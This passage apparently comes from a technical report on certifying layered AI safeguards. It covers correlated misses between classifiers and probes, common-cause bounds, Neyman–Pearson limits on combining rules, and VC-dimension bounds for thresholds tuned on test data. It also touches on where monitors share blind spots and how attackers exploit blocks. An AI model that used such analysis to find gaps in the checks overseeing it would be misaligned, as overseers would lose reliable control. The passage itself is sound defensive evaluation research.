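The model treats the layers as random draws from one population, but builders often choose different kinds of layers on purpose. Each layer then needs its own difficulty function, and the joint miss rate for two layers is $p_1p_2$ plus the covariance of $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair misses less often than independence predicts. For example, a probe that reacts to the meaning of scattered code fragments might well catch the inputs a text classifier is most likely to miss. But knowing how the layers were designed isn't enough to determine the sign or size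 of the covariance.

### Tests of independence

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of ordinary software fail independently. Programmers at two universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level, but limited the conclusion to the particular problem they had set. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, add that the versions were extremely reliable individually. The versions nonetheless failed on the same inputs far more often than expected.

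Recent measurements also suggest that language models' errors are correlated, though most of them measure something slightly different from joint misses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 349 models to about 12,000 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% for random choice. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the analysis allowed for company and architecture, so making layers more accurate may not make their errors more independent.

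Buying from two vendors may not help either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

These agreement rates can't be used directly in a calculation for a safeguard. Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, but two layers that both err on a harmful item always make the same error, because both pass it. The calculation needs to include how often both layers err. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes this into account by dividing the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong. With only two possible verdicts, this is the number of harmful items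 that both layers miss divided by the number that at least one misses. For the input classifier and the probe, that ratio would be 2.3% if their errors were independent and 80% if the input classifier missed everything the probe missed.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 failed together on 1.6%. The best model was wrong 9.5% of the time. If the models' errors were independent, the other fourteen would have to be wrong about 88% of the time to produce that joint failure rate. This is impossible because a majority vote of the 15 was right on 84% of the questions, so the errors were not independent.

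On the same benchmark, the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because the models tended to fail together. A safeguard that requires every layer to pass an item will block a harmful one if any layer catches it, so for harmful items the 98.4% figure is a better comparison than the majority vote.

The highest correlations come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research typically found 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so the 0.77 figure probably doesn't apply to jailbreak detection. However, even a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 would make the product rule useless for a safeguard.

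### A limit set by common causes

Eslamimehr also gives a bound for layers that are independent most of the time. Suppose that some common cause, such as a new type of disguise that no layer has learned to recognise, affects at most a share $\gamma$ of harmful items. On all other items the layers miss independently, with probabilities of at most $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_k$. In the worst case every layer misses every affected item, so

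$$p\;\le\;\gamma+(1-\gamma)\prod_j\varepsilon_j.$$

With $\gamma=0.5\%$ and miss rates of 5%, 4% and 2% on the unaffected items, the bound is 0.504%. The layers' miss rates contribute only 0.004 percentage points of that. Adding a fourth layer that misses 1% of unaffected items would lower the bound to 0.50004%, while halving $\gamma$ would lower it to 0.254%.

A company with a target of 0.1% therefore can't certify its safeguard from these assumptions unless $\gamma$ is at most 0.1%, however good the individual layers become. Eslamimehr presents this as the formal argument for using different vendors, training data and types of input across layers. In the example with hard items, $\gamma$ would be 2% and the bound just over 2%. The true joint rate is lower, at 1.46%, because the layers catch some hard items and the bound assumes they catch none.

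Finding $\gamma$ is difficult. Eslamimehr treats it as a quantity to measure in red-team exercises, but testing the layers separately can't determine it, and a test that runs all the layers on the same items already gives the joint miss rate. The common-cause formula is most useful for planning, since it indicates when improving individual layers is no longer worthwhile.

### Two bounds that assume independence

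Researchers still publish bounds that multiply the layers' error rates. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) proposes an agent that may act only when separate verifiers, such as one for a web page's code and one for the screenshot, support the facts behind the action. It bounds the chance that every verifier is wrong by the product of their error rates, "under pairwise independence". That assumption is enough for two verifiers but not for three, because three events can be independent in every pair and still all occur together more often than the product implies. With miss rates of 5%, 4% and 2%, the joint rate under pairwise independence can be as high as 0.08%, twenty times the product. Zhang and colleagues do warn that the product becomes optimistic when an attacker controls both the page code and the screenshot.

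Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, apply a similar assumption to false alarms. Their detector, AEGIS, looks for instructions hidden in material that a model retrieves, such as web pages and emails. It reads the activations at several depths of a single network. In the version covered by the bound, each depth votes, and the detector raises an alarm if at least $\Gamma$ of the $L$ depths vote for one. If each depth wrongly flags at most a share $\beta$ of benign inputs and the votes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives

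$$q\le\exp\left(-2L\left(\frac{\Gamma}{L}-\beta\right)^2\right).$$

Without independence, a much weaker bound holds. Benign inputs receive at most $L\beta$ false votes on average, so at most a fraction $L\beta/\Gamma$ of them can receive $\Gamma$ or more. The table uses Chen and colleagues' illustrative $\beta$ of 10% and a simple majority.

| Depths voting | Votes needed | Exact rate if independent | Hoeffding bound if independent | Bound for any dependence |
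|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.27% | 4.5% | 17.5% |

The exponential decline depends entirely on the assumption that the votes are independent. If any form of dependence between them is allowed, adding depths doesn't lower the guaranteed limit at all. Independence is also hard to defend here, because each depth of a network computes its activations from those of the depth before. Chen and colleagues concede in their limitations that the assumption may fail and that their formula is then "an optimistic upper bound". Because the formula can then give a number below the true rate, its result should be reported as an estimate rather than a guarantee.

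Their measurements show no such decline. With three, five and seven depths starting halfway through the network, the false-block rate was 5.75%, 5.25% and 4.75% on Llama3-8B, and 1.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% on Llama3.1-8B. These results don't cleanly refute the binomial prediction, because AEGIS by default adds up scores instead of counting votes. Chen and colleagues also set its threshold to give 5% false alarms on benign calibration data, which would tend to keep the rate near 5% however many depths took part. A proper test would fix a threshold for each depth, count the votes on new benign inputs, and compare the result with the prediction.

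### What another layer can achieve

On a fixed set of inputs, adding a layer under the unanimous-pass rule lowers the false-pass rate by the share of harmful items that only the new layer flags, and raises the false-block rate by the share of benign items that only the new layer flags. This holds however the layers' errors are correlated. A layer with a very low miss rate of its own can still leave the false-pass rate unchanged if the other layers already catch every harmful item it catches.

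Adding a layer can increase misses if the team also loosens the existing layers' thresholds to offset the new layer's false blocks.

Blocking an input can also change the inputs that follow. Ray ran an agent on 389 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate based on a 3-billion-parameter model. The gate stopped 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with the gate in place. A gate based on a 7-billion-parameter model stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only with it in place. Ray attributes these new successes to blocks changing what the agent proposes next. Human attackers also react to blocks, and can work on one layer after another.

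Builders can also leave the layers alone and look for a better combining rule. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, limits what they can gain. For any fixed information about an item, the lowest false-block rate at a given false-pass rate comes from ranking the possible observations by how much more common they are among harmful items than benign ones, and blocking from the top of the list. Suppose the only information is the verdicts of the input classifier and the probe, and that their errors overlap as follows:

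| Verdicts | Harmful items | Benign items | Ratio | $p$ if the safeguard blocks down to this row | $q$ if the safeguard blocks down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 92.5% | 0.1% | 925 | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Only the probe flags | 3.5% | 0.1% | 35 | 4.0% | 0.2% |
| Only the input classifier flags | 2.5% | 0.2% | 12.5 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Neither flags | 1.5% | 99.6% | 0.015 | 0% | 100% |

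Blocking only the items in the top row is the unanimous-block rule, and blocking those in the top three rows is the unanimous-pass rule. Straight lines between the points represent rules that block some items at random. The points and lines together form the Neyman–Pearson frontier, and no combination of these two verdicts can do better. Halving the misses from 1.5% to 0.75% would require blocking half of the items that neither layer flags, which would raise the false-block rate from 0.4% to about 50%.

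Ray applies the lemma to guardrails and concludes that no rule, ensemble or wrapper using the same information can beat the frontier, though more information can improve it. The raw scores contain more information than the verdicts, since two scores just below their thresholds are more suspicious than two scores near zero. A new layer can help if it extracts something from the exchange that the existing scores don't contain. Even then, the frontier improves only where the new information changes which items are worth blocking.

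With a weak classifier, a small reduction in misses can require blocking many more legitimate requests. When Ray set a threshold for the language model Gemma-2-9B to keep misses below 10% on short agent instructions, the model missed 1% of the violations and blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions. Some of the overblocking occurred because there were only 35 violations, half of them used for calibration, so the threshold had to be cautious.

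### Recording all the verdicts together

Testers can avoid all the assumptions about dependence by running every layer on the same items and recording each verdict. Here is one possible result for the 3,000 harmful items in the running example, with the same individual miss rates of 5%, 4% and 2%:

| Layers that miss the item | Items |
|---|---|
| None | 2,725 |
| Input classifier only | 111 |
| Probe only | 80 |
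| Output classifier only | 35 |
| Input classifier and probe | 24 |
| Input classifier and output classifier | 9 |
| Probe and output classifier | 10 |
| All three | 6 |

The whole safeguard misses 6 items, which gives the upper bound of 0.39% from the previous section. If the testers had kept only the three separate totals, their best upper bound would have been about 2.5%, based on the output classifier's 60 misses.

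Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the correct combined rate if each rate is measured on the items that the earlier layers missed. The input classifier misses 150 items, or 5% of the total. The probe misses 30 of those 150, or 20%, although its overall miss rate is 4%. The output classifier misses 6 of those 30, also 20%, although its overall miss rate is 2%. The product of 5%, 20% and 20% is 0.2%, which matches the observed rate.

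The table also shows what each layer contributes. Without the output classifier, the safeguard would miss 30 items instead of 6. It would miss 15 without the probe and 16 without the input classifier. The input classifier has the worst miss rate of the three, yet removing it would add about as many misses as removing the probe. Dung and Mai make the same argument about research priorities, that a technique that fails more often can be more valuable if it fails in different cases from the others.

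A deployed safeguard usually stops at the first block, so the output classifier has nothing to score if the input classifier rejects the request. To collect such a table, testers therefore need to turn off blocking in a secure test environment, let the model finish its answer, and store every layer's score. They should do the same for the benign items, where the overlap between the layers' false blocks determines how many extra ones each layer causes.

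A team that has saved the scores can calculate how any other threshold or combining rule would have performed on the same items. But once the team adopts the one that did best, the safeguard is no longer fixed independently of those items.

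## Growth functions and VC bounds for combined classifiers

Suppose a team tries 1,000 settings of its safeguard on the 3,000 harmful items, and every setting has a true false-pass rate of 0.2%. Each setting has about a 0.25% chance of blocking all 3,000 items. If the settings' errors were independent, the chance that at least one setting would block all 3,000 items would be above 90%. The team would adopt that setting, and the formula for a frozen safeguard would then give an upper bound of 0.10%, half the true rate.

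The formula fails here because the team chose the setting by looking at the results. *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* (Do, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) explains that observed and true performance are close for a fixed classifier by the law of large numbers, but may not be for a classifier selected because it did well on the sample.

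To allow for such a choice, testers need a bound that holds for every candidate at once. Write $\mathcal H$ for the family of candidates, $p(h)$ for the true false-pass rate of candidate $h$, and $\hat p(h)$ for the share of harmful test items that it passes. The guarantee has the form

$$\Pr_S\bigl[\,p(h)\le\hat p(h)+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }h\in\mathcal H\,\bigr]\ge 1-\delta.$$

This covers whichever candidate the team adopts, however it searched, provided the candidate belongs to the family.

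Testers can add up the failure probabilities of the separate bounds when they have a short list of settings fixed in advance. That doesn't work for a threshold, which can take infinitely many values. Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved this around 1970 by counting the different results the settings can produce on a finite set of items.

### Counting patterns of verdicts

Suppose a layer blocks an item if its score is at least $t$, and three items have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7 both block only the third item, so on these items they are the same classifier. As $t$ rises, the layer blocks all three items, then the top two, then the top one, then none. Only these four of the eight ways to block or pass three items can occur, because the layer never passes an item while blocking one with a lower score.

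The growth function $\Pi(m)$ of a family is the largest number of different pass/block patterns that the family can produce on $m$ items. For a single threshold,

$$\Pi(m)=m+1.$$

On 6,000 items, that is at most 6,001 patterns. A family with no restrictions could produce $2^{6000}$, a number with 1,807 digits.

A family "shatters" a set of items if it can produce every possible pattern on them. The family's VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. A single threshold has VC dimension 1 because it can block or pass any one item, but given two items with different scores, it can't block only the lower one.

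*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the VC dimension of several other families. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, because an interval can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Half-spaces in $N$ dimensions have VC dimension $N+1$. A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is the region that a linear probe on $N$ activations blocks.

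### The Sauer–Shelah lemma

The VC dimension is a single number, and the Sauer–Shelah lemma uses it to limit the whole growth function. If a family has VC dimension $d$, then

$$\Pi(m)\le\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i}\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d,$$

where the second inequality requires $m\ge d\ge1$. Up to $m=d$ the number of patterns doubles with each additional item. Beyond that it grows no faster than a polynomial. For $d=1$ the sum is $1+m$, which matches the count for one threshold exactly.

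The proof depends on a slightly stronger claim, that any collection of $P$ different patterns shatters at least $P$ sets of items, counting the empty set. A single pattern shatters the empty set. A larger collection has an item $x$ that some patterns block and others pass, which splits the collection into two groups. By induction, each group shatters at least as many sets as it has patterns. None of these sets contains $x$, because all the patterns in a group agree on $x$.

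If only one group shatters a set, the whole collection shatters it too, so it counts once. If both groups shatter a set $T$, every pattern on $T$ occurs with $x$ blocked and with $x$ passed, so the whole collection shatters both $T$ and $T$ with $x$ added. These two sets match the two times $T$ was counted, once in each group. The whole collection therefore shatters at least $P$ sets. A family of VC dimension $d$ can't shatter any set with more than $d$ items, so $P$ is at most the number of sets with at most $d$ items, which is the sum in the lemma.

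### Several layers

Suppose a safeguard has $k$ layers, each from a family with growth function $\Pi$. On any $m$ items, each layer can produce at most $\Pi(m)$ patterns, so all the layers together can produce at most $\Pi(m)^k$ joint patterns. A fixed combining rule turns each joint pattern into one pattern of decisions. It can merge two joint patterns but can't split one, so the whole safeguard also has at most

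$$\Pi(m)^k$$

patterns. This holds for the unanimous-pass rule, the unanimous-block rule and any other fixed rule. If the layers come from different families, testers multiply the separate growth functions.

Three layers with one threshold each can produce at most $(m+1)^3$ patterns. The two-threshold cascade that Google's researchers use has about half as many patterns as two separate one-threshold layers, because both thresholds apply to the same probe score and the lower one can't exceed the upper one. With the language model's verdicts fixed, there are at most $(m+1)(m+2)/2$ ways to place the two thresholds among $m$ scores.

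The same growth function applies to both error rates. Reversing every verdict in a pattern swaps passes and blocks, and different patterns stay different. A family and its complement, which reverses all the family's verdicts, therefore have the same growth function and VC dimension. Testers only have to insert the number of items for each population.

The composition rule also limits the VC dimension of the whole safeguard. If it shatters $m$ items, it produces all $2^m$ patterns on them, so

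$$2^m\le\Pi(m)^k\le\left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^{dk}.$$

At $m=2dk\log_2(3k)$, this would require $9k\le2e\log_2(3k)$, which is false for every $k\ge1$. It is false for larger $m$ as well, because the left side of the inequality grows faster than the right. Hence

$$\text{VC dimension of the safeguard}\le 2dk\log_2(3k).$$

Blumer and colleagues proved this bound for unions and intersections of $k$ sets from one family. Under the unanimous-pass rule, the set of blocked items is the union of the sets flagged by the individual layers, and the set of passed items is the intersection of the sets they pass.

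### Whether the logarithm is necessary

The VC dimension of $k$ combined layers can grow faster than $dk$. Eisenstat and Angluin showed in 2007 that it reaches the order of $dk\log k$ for some abstract families of dimension 5 or more, and Eisenstat later extended the result to dimensions 2 to 4. For families of dimension 1, the combined dimension is at most $k$. A combined dimension of about $dk$ would be natural to expect, since $k$ layers have $k$ times as many adjustable parts as one. Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa (2018) report in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* that several papers had wrongly assumed this for half-spaces.

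Those examples left open whether ordinary half-spaces behave better, but Csikós and colleagues showed that they don't in four or more dimensions. They start from a collection of boxes such that, for any subset, a few points can hit every box outside the subset and no box in it. They then map each box to a point and each hitting point to a half-space, which gives a set of points that unions of $k$ half-spaces shatter. Reversing the half-spaces gives the same result for intersections.

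For a safeguard with three layers, the logarithm matters less than it might appear from this result. In $d$ dimensions with $k$ layers, where $d$ is even and $k$ is a power of two, the construction shatters $dk(\log_2k+3)/8$ points, which is more than $dk$ only when $k$ is over 32. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) also constructs sets of points on which intersections of half-spaces have a VC dimension proportional to $dk$, without the logarithm, so whether the logarithm appears depends on which items can occur.

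The constant in the upper bound is also loose. In *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025) found that unions of two lines in the plane have VC dimension 5 and unions of three lines have VC dimension 9. A single line has VC dimension 2, so the general formula gives upper bounds of about 21 and 38 for these unions.

For tuned thresholds under the unanimous-pass rule, a direct argument shows that the VC dimension is at most 3, compared with a limit of 19 from the formula. In any set of four items, we can mark one with the highest score for each of the three layers, which leaves at least one item unmarked. Any thresholds that pass all the marked items also pass the unmarked one, so the safeguard can't shatter the four items.

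### The VC inequality, step by step

The growth function counts patterns on a finite set, but the true false-pass rate covers all harmful items that could occur. The proof of the VC inequality therefore replaces the true rate with the rate on a second, imaginary test set, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) calls a "ghost sample" because nobody has to collect it.

Suppose that for some candidate $h$ the true rate and the observed rate differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Draw a second set of $n$ harmful items from the same distribution. The rate of $h$ on this set has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, so by Chebyshev's inequality it lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the true rate with a probability of at least one half, as long as $n\varepsilon^2\ge2$. In that case the rates of $h$ on the two sets differ by more than $\varepsilon/2$. It follows that

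$$\Pr[\text{some }h\text{ is off by more than }\varepsilon]\le 2\Pr\bigl[\text{some }h\text{ differs by more than }\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\text{ between the sets}\bigr].$$

The true rate has disappeared from the right-hand side, and only $2n$ items remain.

Pair the first item of one set with the first item of the other, and so on. For each pair, toss a fair coin and swap the two items if it comes up heads. Since all the items are independent draws from one distribution, the swaps don't change the probability of any result. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this step with random plus and minus signs.

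With the $2n$ items and one pattern of verdicts on them held fixed, the difference between the two sets' rates is an average of $n$ terms, one for each pair. A pair's term is zero if the safeguard treats both items alike, and otherwise $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the coin. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that this average exceeds $\varepsilon/2$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}$.

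The family may contain infinitely many candidates, but those with the same verdicts on the $2n$ items also have the same difference between the two sets. There are at most $\Pi(2n)$ patterns to consider. The probability that at least one of them shows a large difference is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities, so

$$\Pr_S\bigl[\,|p(h)-\hat p(h)|>\varepsilon\text{ for some }h\,\bigr]\le 4\,\Pi(2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/8}.$$

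One factor of 2 comes from introducing the second set, and the other comes from covering errors in both directions. Testers who only want an upper bound can drop the latter. *Uniform Risk Bounds for Learning with Dependent Data Sequences* (2023) proves that version, with $2\Pi(2n)$ in place of $4\Pi(2n)$, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) solves it for the margin:

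$$p(h)\le\hat p(h)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2\,\Pi(2n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A bound of this kind is informative only if $\ln\Pi(2n)$ is much smaller than $n$. The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that, for a fixed VC dimension $d$, $\ln\Pi(2n)$ grows only like $d\ln n$, so enough data make the bound arbitrarily small. If the family can produce all $2^{2n}$ patterns for every $n$, the logarithm grows as fast as $n$ and the bound never shrinks.

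### When the chosen setting has no misses

Like Hoeffding's bound for a frozen safeguard, the general inequality is too loose when errors are rare. For a candidate that misses none of the test items, Blumer and colleagues use a sharper inequality:

$$\Pr_S\bigl[\,\hat p(h)=0\text{ and }p(h)>\varepsilon\text{ for some }h\,\bigr]\le 2\,\Pi(2n)\,2^{-n\varepsilon/2}.$$

The proof again uses an imagined second set of $n$ items. If a candidate's true false-pass rate is above $\varepsilon$, it will miss at least $n\varepsilon/2$ of these new items with probability at least one half, provided $n\varepsilon$ isn't very small. The event to bound is then that the candidate makes at least this many misses on the second set and none on the first. If fair coin flips assign the items of each pair to the two sets, each miss has a one-in-two chance of landing in the second set, so the probability that they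 all do is at most $2^{-n\varepsilon/2}$. Summing this bound over the patterns gives the result.

Solving for $\varepsilon$ gives an upper confidence bound for any setting with no misses:

$$U=\frac{2}{n}\left(\log_2\Pi(2n)+\log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

In the running example, suppose the team trained all three layers on other data, then used the 3,000 harmful items to tune one threshold per layer. The three thresholds can produce at most $6{,}001^3$ (about 216 billion) patterns on 6,000 items. The general inequality gives a margin of about 28 percentage points, whatever the observed rate. The inequality for clean results gives an upper bound of 2.9%.

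The second figure is easy to check by hand. At a false-pass rate of 2.9%, we would expect about 86 misses in 3,000 new items, and half of that is 43. The probability that coin tosses put all 43 misses in the second set is about one in 8.8 trillion. Multiplying by 216 billion patterns, and by 2 for the step that introduced the second set, gives about 5%.

For a frozen safeguard, with no tuning, the exact bound would be 0.10%. Part of the gap comes from the proof, since the formula gives 0.35% even when the family has just one member and $\Pi(2n)=1$. The remaining 2.5 percentage points allow for the choice of thresholds.

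Counting the patterns more carefully improves the bound only a little, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the count. With a VC dimension of 3, the Sauer–Shelah lemma reduces the count from 216 billion to 36 billion and the bound to 2.7%. A team that tunes the weights and threshold of a weighted sum of two scores gets the same bound, because such a rule is a half-plane in the two scores and half-planes also have VC dimension 3. This applies to designs like that of Cunningham and colleagues, which adds a probe's score to a classifier's, if a team fits the weights on the test items.

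### A few misses, and false blocks

A tuned safeguard may still miss a few items. Blumer and colleagues point to bounds by Vapnik on the deviation relative to the true rate, which require smaller samples when the observed rate is low. In a standard form, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate satisfies

$$p(h)-\hat p(h)\le\sqrt{\frac{4\,p(h)\,\ln(4\,\Pi(2n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For three tuned thresholds and 6 misses in 3,000, solving this for $p$ gives an upper bound of 4.5%. The frozen safeguard's bound with the same count is 0.39%, and the general VC inequality would give almost 29%.

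For false blocks, the team uses the same growth function with the 30,000 benign items. Three tuned thresholds can produce at most $60{,}001^3$ patterns on 60,000 items. With 30 wrong blocks, the bound on the false-block rate is 0.68%, compared with 0.14% for a frozen safeguard. The bounds on both error rates hold for every setting of the thresholds, so the team can trade one rate against the other on these data without a further correction.

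These bounds still require independent items. If the 3,000 prompts come from 100 templates with 30 variants each, the swaps in the proof are valid for whole templates but not for single prompts. With three tuned thresholds and no misses, $n$ in the formula falls to 100 while the number of patterns can stay at 216 billion, so the bound becomes 86%.

### Linear probes fitted on the test items

Thresholds are a small part of most classifiers. Suppose instead that all three layers are linear probes, each reading 4,096 activations, and that the team fits their weights on the test items. A half-space in 4,096 dimensions has VC dimension 4,097. For three of them, Blumer and colleagues' formula gives

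$$2\times4{,}097\times3\times\log_2 9\approx78{,}000.$$

Solving $2^m\le\Pi(m)^3$ numerically, with the Sauer–Shelah limit for $\Pi$, lowers this to about 67,000. Either number is far above 3,000.

Even one probe is too flexible for the bound to be useful. It can produce every pattern of verdicts on 3,000 items unless their activations are arranged in a special way. A probe can therefore fit those items perfectly even if their labels are meaningless, so a perfect fit by itself is no evidence about new items. On the 6,000 items that the proof considers, the family of probes can produce practically all $2^{6000}$ patterns, and the formula for clean results gives an upper bound of 400% on the error rate.

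This failure isn't only due to a loose proof. Blumer and colleagues also give a lower bound for learning from $m$ examples. They take a set of $d$ items that the family shatters and let each item occur equally often. The learner sees at most $m$ of them. On every item it hasn't seen, half of the possible labellings that fit the data say "harmful" and half say "benign", so for at least one labelling the learner's average error is at least

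$$\frac{d-m}{2d}.$$

With $d=4{,}097$ and $m=3{,}000$, that is about 13%. They also report a later result that a family of dimension $d$ can require at least $(d-1)/(32\varepsilon)$ examples to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with high confidence. For one such probe, an error of 1% can require at least 12,800 examples.

These lower bounds apply to total error on a deliberately unfavourable distribution. A real probe trained on 3,000 examples may do much better. A fresh test set can show that it does, which the VC dimension and training results cannot do alone.

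The next table shows how many harmful items are needed, assuming no misses, for 95% confidence. The first row uses the exact formula for a frozen safeguard, and the other rows use the growth function.

| What the team fits on the harmful test items | Bound after 0 misses in 3,000 | Items needed for 1% | Items needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10% | 299 | 2,995 |
| One threshold | 1.2% | about 3,600 | about 43,500 |
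| Three thresholds | 2.9% | about 9,600 | about 118,000 |
| One linear probe | no useful bound | about 11 million | about 144 million |
| Three linear probes | no useful bound | about 38 million | about 470 million |

Blumer and colleagues also give a ready-made sample size for families of VC dimension $d$,

$$n\ge\max\left(\frac4\varepsilon\log_2\frac2\delta,\ \frac{8d}{\varepsilon}\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

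which is simpler to use but larger. For three thresholds, with $d=3$, and a target of 1%, it requires about 24,800 items instead of 9,600.

The probe figures assume one list of activations per exchange, such as an average over all its tokens. Many deployed probes instead score every token and block the exchange if any score crosses the threshold. If each exchange has 1,000 tokens, the verdicts on $m$ exchanges depend on the pattern over $1{,}000m$ tokens, so the growth function is at most $\Pi(1{,}000m)$. For a single probe, this raises the limit on the VC dimension from 4,097 to about 63,000, nearly as much as adding two more probes does. A tuned threshold avoids this increase because only the highest score in each exchange matters, so $m$ exchanges still allow $m+1$ patterns.

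### Fine-tuned language models

Input and output classifiers are often fine-tuned language models, meaning existing models trained further on labelled examples. Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact VC dimension of such a classifier, but it can be bounded from above. Blumer and colleagues observed that shattering $d$ items takes $2^d$ different classifiers, so a finite family has a VC dimension of at most the base-2 logarithm of its size. A model with one billion adjustable 16-bit weights has at most $2^{16\text{ billion}}$ versions, and therefore a VC dimension of at most 16 billion.

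The true VC dimension may be much smaller, but it would have to be below 20 for a test of 3,000 items to give a bound of 10%. At 20, the bound for a clean result is about 13%. Large neural networks can usually memorise any set of verdicts on a few thousand distinct prompts, and a model that can do this has a VC dimension of at least a few thousand. Fine-tuning only a million added weights lowers the upper limit to 16 million, which is still far too high.

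Counting adjustable parameters isn't a safe substitute for the VC dimension either. Do and colleagues consider classifiers that flag everything within an adjustable distance of a movable centre, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. In 4,096 dimensions, such a classifier has 4,097 parameters but a VC dimension of at least about 6,800. They also show that some other ways of measuring distance give an infinite VC dimension in as few as three dimensions.

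A classifier can perform well even if its VC bound is useless, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of items, including the unfavourable ones in Blumer and colleagues' lower bound. Do and colleagues show that some generally hard problems become easy if the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface and the distribution is well behaved. A model's activations on harmful exchanges may have this structure. But a team that relies on this has to justify that assumption, and attackers have a reason to look for exchanges where it fails. Researchers have also defined an adversarial VC dimension for attackers who can alter the items within stated limits.

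### Which settings to leave open

The growth function only has to count what the team could change in response to the test items. If the team trained a language model on other data and fixed it before looking at the test items, the model is just a procedure that assigns a score to each exchange, and its billions of weights add nothing to the count. If the team then tunes one threshold on that score, the growth function is $m+1$, the same as for a keyword counter.

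The count must also include changes that the team would have made after a worse result. Suppose a team plans to tune three thresholds and, if no setting works well enough, retrain the probe on the test items. If it reports a bound for three thresholds whether or not it retrains, its claims can be wrong more than 5% of the time, because when it retrains, it chooses from a much larger family of classifiers.

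Even for a few thresholds, the VC bound is often much looser than necessary. Suppose the team sets a single layer's threshold at the lowest score of any harmful test item, which is the loosest setting with no misses. The true false-pass rate can then exceed $U$ only if none of the 3,000 items fell in the lowest-scoring share $U$ of the harmful distribution. The probability of that is at most $(1-U)^{3000}$. The exact bound is therefore 0.10%, the same as for a frozen safeguard, while the VC formula gives 1.2%.

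When the team tunes several thresholds, splitting the data is usually better than relying on the growth function. The team can tune on 1,500 randomly chosen harmful items, freeze the safeguard and test it on the other 1,500. If it misses none of those, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.20%, compared with 2.9% for tuning all three thresholds on the full 3,000. The split also works for probes and fine-tuned models, where the VC formula gives no useful bound. The growth function is more useful when the team has already tuned a few settings on all its harmful items and can't obtain new ones.

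## Tuning thresholds and reusing test data

A team that splits its 3,000 harmful items gets the 0.20% bound only if the safeguard misses nothing in the second half. Suppose the team tunes a single layer and picks the loosest threshold that misses nothing in the first half. The lowest-scoring of all 3,000 items is equally likely to be in either half, and if it is in the second, it gets through. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 50%, and one miss in 1,500 raises the bound to 0.32%. Setting the threshold a little stricter than the first half requires makes a clean test more likely but also causes more false blocks. If the team instead adjusts the threshold after a miss and retests on the same 1,500 items, the safeguard is no longer frozen.

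The tuning and test sets don't have to be the same size. Tuning a few thresholds takes little data, so a team might tune on 500 items and test on 2,500, which gives a bound of 0.12%. Items from the same template should all go in the same set, because otherwise the test set contains near-copies of items the team tuned on.

### Correcting for a list of settings

A team that can't spare any harmful items for tuning can write down every setting it might adopt before it looks at the results. If the list has $N$ settings and each bound may fail with probability $\delta/N$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. For a setting with no misses, the bound is

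$$U=1-\left(\frac{\delta}{N}\right)^{1/n}.$$

Three layers with 100 possible thresholds each give a million combinations. Each combination's bound must then fail in no more than one in 20 million samples, but the bound rises only to 0.56% because it depends on the logarithm of the number of combinations.

| Procedure, with no misses | Bound |
|---|---|
| Frozen safeguard, 3,000 items | 0.10% |
| Tune on 1,500, test one setting on 1,500 | 0.20% |
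| Tune on 1,500, test a shortlist of ten on 1,500 | 0.35% |
| List of a million settings, 3,000 items | 0.56% |
| List of a billion settings, 3,000 items | 0.79% |
| VC bound for three thresholds, 3,000 items | 2.9% |

The VC bound is higher mainly because its proof introduces an imaginary second test set. The proof also allows for 216 billion patterns, but this explains only part of the gap, because a fixed list of 216 billion settings would give a bound of 0.97%.

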